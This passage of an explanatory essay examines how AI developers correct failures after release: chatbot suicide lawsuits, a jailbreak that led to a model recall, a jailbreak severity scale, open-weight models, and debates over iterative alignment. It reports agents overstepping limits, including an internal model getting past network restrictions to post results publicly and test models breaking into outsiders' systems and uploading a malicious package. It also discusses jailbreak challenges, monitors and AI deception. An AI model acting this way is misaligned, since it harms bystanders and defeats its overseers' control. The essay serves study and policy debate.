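In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. Its classifiers had also sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block content they should have blocked. These general admissions do not establish what happened in Adam's case.

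OpenAI made the main repair on 3 October, when it updated ChatGPT's default model, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). This was 38 days after the Raines sued and 175 days after their son died. By comparison, OpenAI took about five days to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the October update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. For suicide and self-harm the reduction was about 65%, according to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self harm*. Independent clinicians who reviewed difficult test cases found 52% fewer problematic answers than with GPT-4o. In another test, the share of acceptable answers about suicide rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI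 tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. These figures all measure the quality of answers, not how many people the update protected from harm.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which was about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. If, for illustration, 1 in 100 of them received a harmful answer, there would be 12,000 harmful answers a week, and a 65% reduction would leave 4,200. A reduction of that size would be a good start for the teaspoon errors, but here each remaining failure might contribute to a death.

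These users were not hard to find, since by the 3/p rule a random sample of 2,000 weekly users has a 95% chance of including at least one. It is harder to judge whether the chatbot's answers over a long conversation helped or harmed such a person, and to decide what the company should do about it.

#### Deaths after the October update

Some lawsuits concern deaths that happened after OpenAI repaired ChatGPT's default model. Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man from Colorado, died by suicide about a month later. His mother alleges that ChatGPT had romanticised death in its conversations with him, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. The suit says he was using an older version of ChatGPT, so the repair may never have reached him.

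Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His parents say he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days earlier, and that OpenAI warned neither them nor the authorities, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The following month, OpenAI added a feature that lets ChatGPT contact another person if a user reports suicidal intentions. But Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI* notes that some of these protections work only for adults who have agreed to them in advance. A teenager like Mathias might still be unprotected.

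#### What the courts have decided

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, has faced similar suits. The best known concerns Sewell Setzer III, who died in 2024 at age 14. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that the court treated the chatbot as a product because his mother's claims were about particular design features. The court was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. These rulings help other families bring claims, but they do not decide whether the chatbot caused his death. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

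A California court has coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines'. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a lawyers' summary of eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In August 2026 the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A federal judge had ruled in April that a separate suit over a murder and suicide could continue, but the ruling addressed only whether the suit duplicated one in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

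The number of cases is still growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The attorneys general mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. Four private suits followed the same day, including the Habibs'. None of the rulings described here decides whether a chatbot caused a death.

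It will be hard to establish whether a chatbot caused a death. Among the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal intent, some will die whatever a chatbot tells them, and others may be alive partly because it persuaded them to seek help. Lawsuits reveal only the worst outcomes. Researchers would have to compare similar people who received different answers, and deliberately giving some people bad answers would be unethical. A company therefore cannot wait for proof of harm before acting, as it might with an ordinary fault.

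### Dangerous knowledge

Patching a chatbot does not take back an answer that a user has already read. If the answer helps someone make a weapon, the operator has to hope that its information alone was not enough to make one.

After consulting outside experts, Anthropic assumed in its May 2025 safeguards report that people with only a basic scientific education would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its defences concentrate on universal jailbreaks because someone who needs that much help would have to get past the safeguards repeatedly.

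A public challenge with earlier classifiers showed how hard they can be to get past. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average. Even after getting seven answers, they spent at least three more hours on the last. They also had a grading system that rated their answers, which a real attacker would lack.

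Anthropic admits that its protection is weaker when someone needs only a little guidance. They might get a useful plan in one short session and spend months carrying it out without the model. The company says it is not confident about how likely this is, and it provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis. It still expects its classifiers to reduce the risk from them.

In the earlier example, a new universal jailbreak appears every 50 days and Anthropic stops each one after five days. An attacker who needs 30 days of help therefore needs six jailbreaks and at least 255 days, which gives the company and the police a long time to notice. But an attacker who needs only one afternoon of help waits at most 45 days for the next jailbreak, so patching hardly protects against them. This is why Peng and colleagues recommended rapid response mainly for low-stakes failures.

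### The recall of Claude Fable 5

The US government acted without waiting for a patch when it learned that researchers at Amazon had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. The model had pointed out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The ban would also have covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

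Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tested whether eight of these models could reproduce the exploit, and all of them did, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but other researchers with access to the report could repeat the test. The company also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

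Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at over 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique. Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. Anthropic can often patch a classifier within ten days, so much of the delay probably went into reviewing the evidence and reaching an agreement with the government.

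For most faults, an operator leaves the chatbot running while engineers work on a patch. A recall stops the harm immediately, but everybody loses the model, including defenders who were using it to repair their own software. In this case the benefit was small if Anthropic's tests were right, because attackers could get the same help from models that stayed online. The government had to act before anyone had settled whether the tests were right. If the jailbreak had given attackers access to all of Fable 5's abilities, waiting three days could have been very harmful.

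#### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners drafted after the recall has four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What gives a low score or zero |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts | Nothing beyond what existing tools provide |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
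| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work on the first or second try | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find the technique online | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Each level of the scale is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software; the flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

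This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to patch first, but it is less useful for measuring the total danger. If several companies release equally capable models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one model adds nothing to what the others provide, so it scores 0, even though together the companies have given attackers a powerful new tool.

The scale also has no axis for how long a fix takes. Assessors can raise the level if no patch is likely soon, but they do not have to. Two jailbreaks could have the same initial score even if one takes a day to fix and the other takes six months.

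### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within a day because every authorised copy ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. The maker of an open-weight model can delete the original download, but the copies that people already have keep working without any connection to the maker. A government order forbidding people to use the model would not switch those copies off either.

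A hosted model would become just as hard to recall if someone stole its weights. Anthropic considers this unlikely because of its security measures, but lists theft among the ways a weapons-maker might get around its safeguards.

The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to make its most important corrections before release. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, so without the removal the new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points. The removal took away 9.5 of those points, about a sixth.

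The effect was probably modest because attacking software takes much the same skills as writing and debugging it, and Moonshot wanted the model to keep those skills. People who have the weights can also train the model on the missing material. Still, every copy of the model includes this kind of correction, and restoring the lost ability takes some effort, whereas leaving out a filter takes none.

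Moonshot published the weights 12 days after releasing the model. That left little time to find rare faults in a model that people may keep using for years.

### Agents that act before anyone can stop them

An agent can do harm without a person following its advice, and it may finish before anybody reads what it has done. Incidents in 2026 showed that this can happen even when only a company's own staff use the model.

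OpenAI had given a limited group of employees a model that was designed to work by itself for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one test, staff asked the model to improve a method for training a small language model and to report its results only on the company's internal chat system. The public benchmark's rules called for participants to post their results online. The model followed those rules and got past restrictions meant to keep it off the internet.

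OpenAI quickly closed the public posting, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited the idea, including one from a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7. No harm resulted, since the posting contained only a better training method. But if it had contained customers' private records, other participants would have seen those too before OpenAI closed it.

In another case, the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something OpenAI would not have approved. OpenAI's existing controls mostly checked one action at a time. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it until the user has looked at it.

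OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks to test these changes. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every program the model was allowed to stop on that computer. It timed out before it ran, so the outcome depended partly on luck. OpenAI has since restored limited access. When it described the episode in July, it had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards for several weeks.

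Here the correction loop worked on a new kind of failure, partly because few people were using the model, the company could see what they were doing, and a pause inconvenienced nobody else. For a chatbot, fixing a problem within a day is fast, but an agent can take thousands of actions in that time, so it needs something like the monitor to intervene while the task is still running.

Anthropic had more serious incidents during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings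 were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

The people whose systems the models entered were not Anthropic's users. They had no rating button, had agreed to no terms of service, and might not have known that an AI was involved. Most methods companies use to find chatbot failures depend on users or their conversations, so these methods do not detect harm to bystanders.

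The incidents also happened during tests, which developers usually think of as the safe stage before release. If a model can attack real systems, testing it is already a kind of deployment. The company needs to contain the test properly because it may not be able to undo the consequences.

### Whether early failures can teach enough

Nearly everyone in the debate over advanced AI accepts that trial and error can fix visible, reversible failures. They disagree about how much developers can learn from these failures about later ones that could be hidden and irreversible.

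#### Wentworth's reasons for doubt

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that people can probably solve any problem they can see and retry, so if AI causes a catastrophe, it will probably be through a problem they couldn't see or couldn't retry. It was already well known that this could happen because an AI's abilities increase suddenly or because it behaves well to deceive its developers. Wentworth concentrates on simpler reasons.

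Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers turn off the messages, so the software fails silently. He thinks RLHF works the same way. People penalise the faults they notice, so training removes some faults and makes others harder to notice. He calls RLHF the only alignment method he knows that actively breaks the cycle of trial and error.

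The booking experiment by Williams and colleagues supports part of this, since filtering out the chatbot's lies led to manipulation that was harder to detect. But any repair, not just RLHF, can hide a problem if the company checks only the cases that prompted it, as *Sleeper Agents* found with training against testers' prompts. Companies can also look for faults in ways that do not depend on the ratings they train on. For example, OpenAI could see what was wrong with GPT-4o after its public release without using an approval score.

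In another of Wentworth's examples, a future AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and people build it all over the world. The AI's owner never asked whether someone could turn the generator into a bomb, and someone could. Testing the generator would not have revealed this, because it never failed as a generator.

An AI could suggest what to ask, but people would still have to judge its answers. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode and another that it lets people see distant places, and he knows too little chemistry to tell who is right. OpenAI's audit for kinds of misbehaviour it has not listed is a partial remedy, but the audit still depends on a model that can recognise them.

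Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly and slowly poisoned people for decades. He says the damage was not obvious and took too long to appear in a laboratory, which is only partly right. Workers at plants making the additive died of lead poisoning in the 1920s, and public health experts warned at the time about lead in exhaust. The problem took so long to correct partly because evidence came slowly and partly because companies were reluctant to stop selling a profitable product. The example therefore also supports the worry that a company may see a problem and leave it alone.

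*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers whether very careful people could improve an AI step by step until it reliably accepted correction. The AI has roughly human ability and has already learned to accept correction in most situations, but not perfectly. The essay gives a 25% chance that a sudden rise in ability would ruin the attempt, a 50% chance that deception would, and a 70% chance that confusion about the goal would. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

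The essay concludes that the plan would be reckless but that nobody has shown it must fail. Wentworth answered that training rewards a model for appearing to accept correction, which may have little to do with how it works inside. He also thinks people who rely on indirect signs usually misunderstand what they are measuring. The 11% figure is a rough guess, and the three dangers are probably not independent, since an AI that is good at deception could also hide a rise in its abilities. Even so, both sides agree the odds are poor, so the essay gives little support to a company that plans to rely on correction alone.

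#### The critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue more generally in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers have to work out their safety methods on AI systems too weak to take over the world, and will at some point apply them to a system that could. If the methods fail then, the system can prevent anyone from correcting it, so there is no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test repeatedly on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs after launch.

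The argument holds whether or not earlier repairs succeeded. A company might fix a thousand chatbot faults and still not know whether its methods work on a system that can resist being fixed. For such a system, u in the formula at the start of this section falls to zero, and h includes everything people value.

Paul Christiano had answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought Yudkowsky often confused the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before it. Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second, because researchers can test their methods on small models of alignment failures. Engineers launch a probe once, but by then they have usually learned from many tests and from earlier probes that failed.

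Christiano also worried that, while a bridge collapse forces the builders to face the fault, nothing may force a company to solve the alignment problem before it builds a dangerous AI system. It may be unclear, too, which experiments resemble the real case. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks earlier experience is worthless. Developers have learned from chatbots, for example, that training on users' approval can produce flattery. But the reply does not answer most of Yudkowsky and Soares's worry. Experience can raise the chance of success on the critical try, but nobody can say by how much until that try is over. Developers may also not know beforehand that the next try is the critical one.

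#### OpenAI's case for gradual release

In deploying its models iteratively, OpenAI assumes that progress is continuous, so each system is good practice for the next. It also says that gradual releases give society time to adapt. After the episode with its long-running model, it argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers need to watch how a model acts in limited use.

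OpenAI qualifies this view. It says that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and that some future risks may be unacceptable whatever the benefits. In such cases, it might give a model only to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed but not the model itself.

Gradual improvement in a model's skills can produce an abrupt change in what it can do. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of its attacks. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. A company that released the 80% model would see almost no successful attacks, and might learn little about the damage later models could do.

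Real agents can notice mistakes and try again, so the change may be less sharp or may come earlier. A careful developer would also measure each step separately and see the improvement long before the first complete attack. Iterative deployment is therefore safer when the company measures the model's abilities to decide on the next release, rather than looking only at how much harm the last one did.

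### If the strongest models stay inside

The correction loop usually begins with a public release, but companies may decide that their strongest models are too dangerous to release. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Such a model could still help employees write code, run experiments and build its successor.

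Internal use makes correction easier in several ways. The company knows every user, can inspect complete records of their work, and can stop the model without cutting off millions of customers. OpenAI paused its long-running model and added safeguards before restoring access. Members of the public also can't jailbreak an internal model, because they have no access to it.

But the company would see far fewer failures. Within a week, the 2,000 employees in the earlier example would probably find a fault that occurs once in 90,000 messages, but not one that occurs once in ten million. Employees also use the model for similar work and may share blind spots. Agents can run for days on one request, so a company could generate more activity than you would expect from its number of employees, but somebody would still have to recognise the failures in it.

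Outsiders would lose most of their ways to find faults. Independent researchers could not test the model, journalists could not report strange answers, and nobody could collect a bounty unless the company invited them in. The company would decide which failures to disclose, possibly while under commercial pressure to continue. Outside testers with access to the model and its logs could replace some of this scrutiny, but only if they were free to publish serious findings.

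Keeping a model internal does not make the stakes low either, and Anthropic told Axios that it does not make the model safe. OpenAI's model made its unauthorised public posting during a limited internal trial, and Anthropic's models broke into outsiders' systems when they were still meant to be confined to a test. A model that helps train its successor could also pass on a fault that employees had not noticed, and the successor might then help with the tests meant to find that fault.
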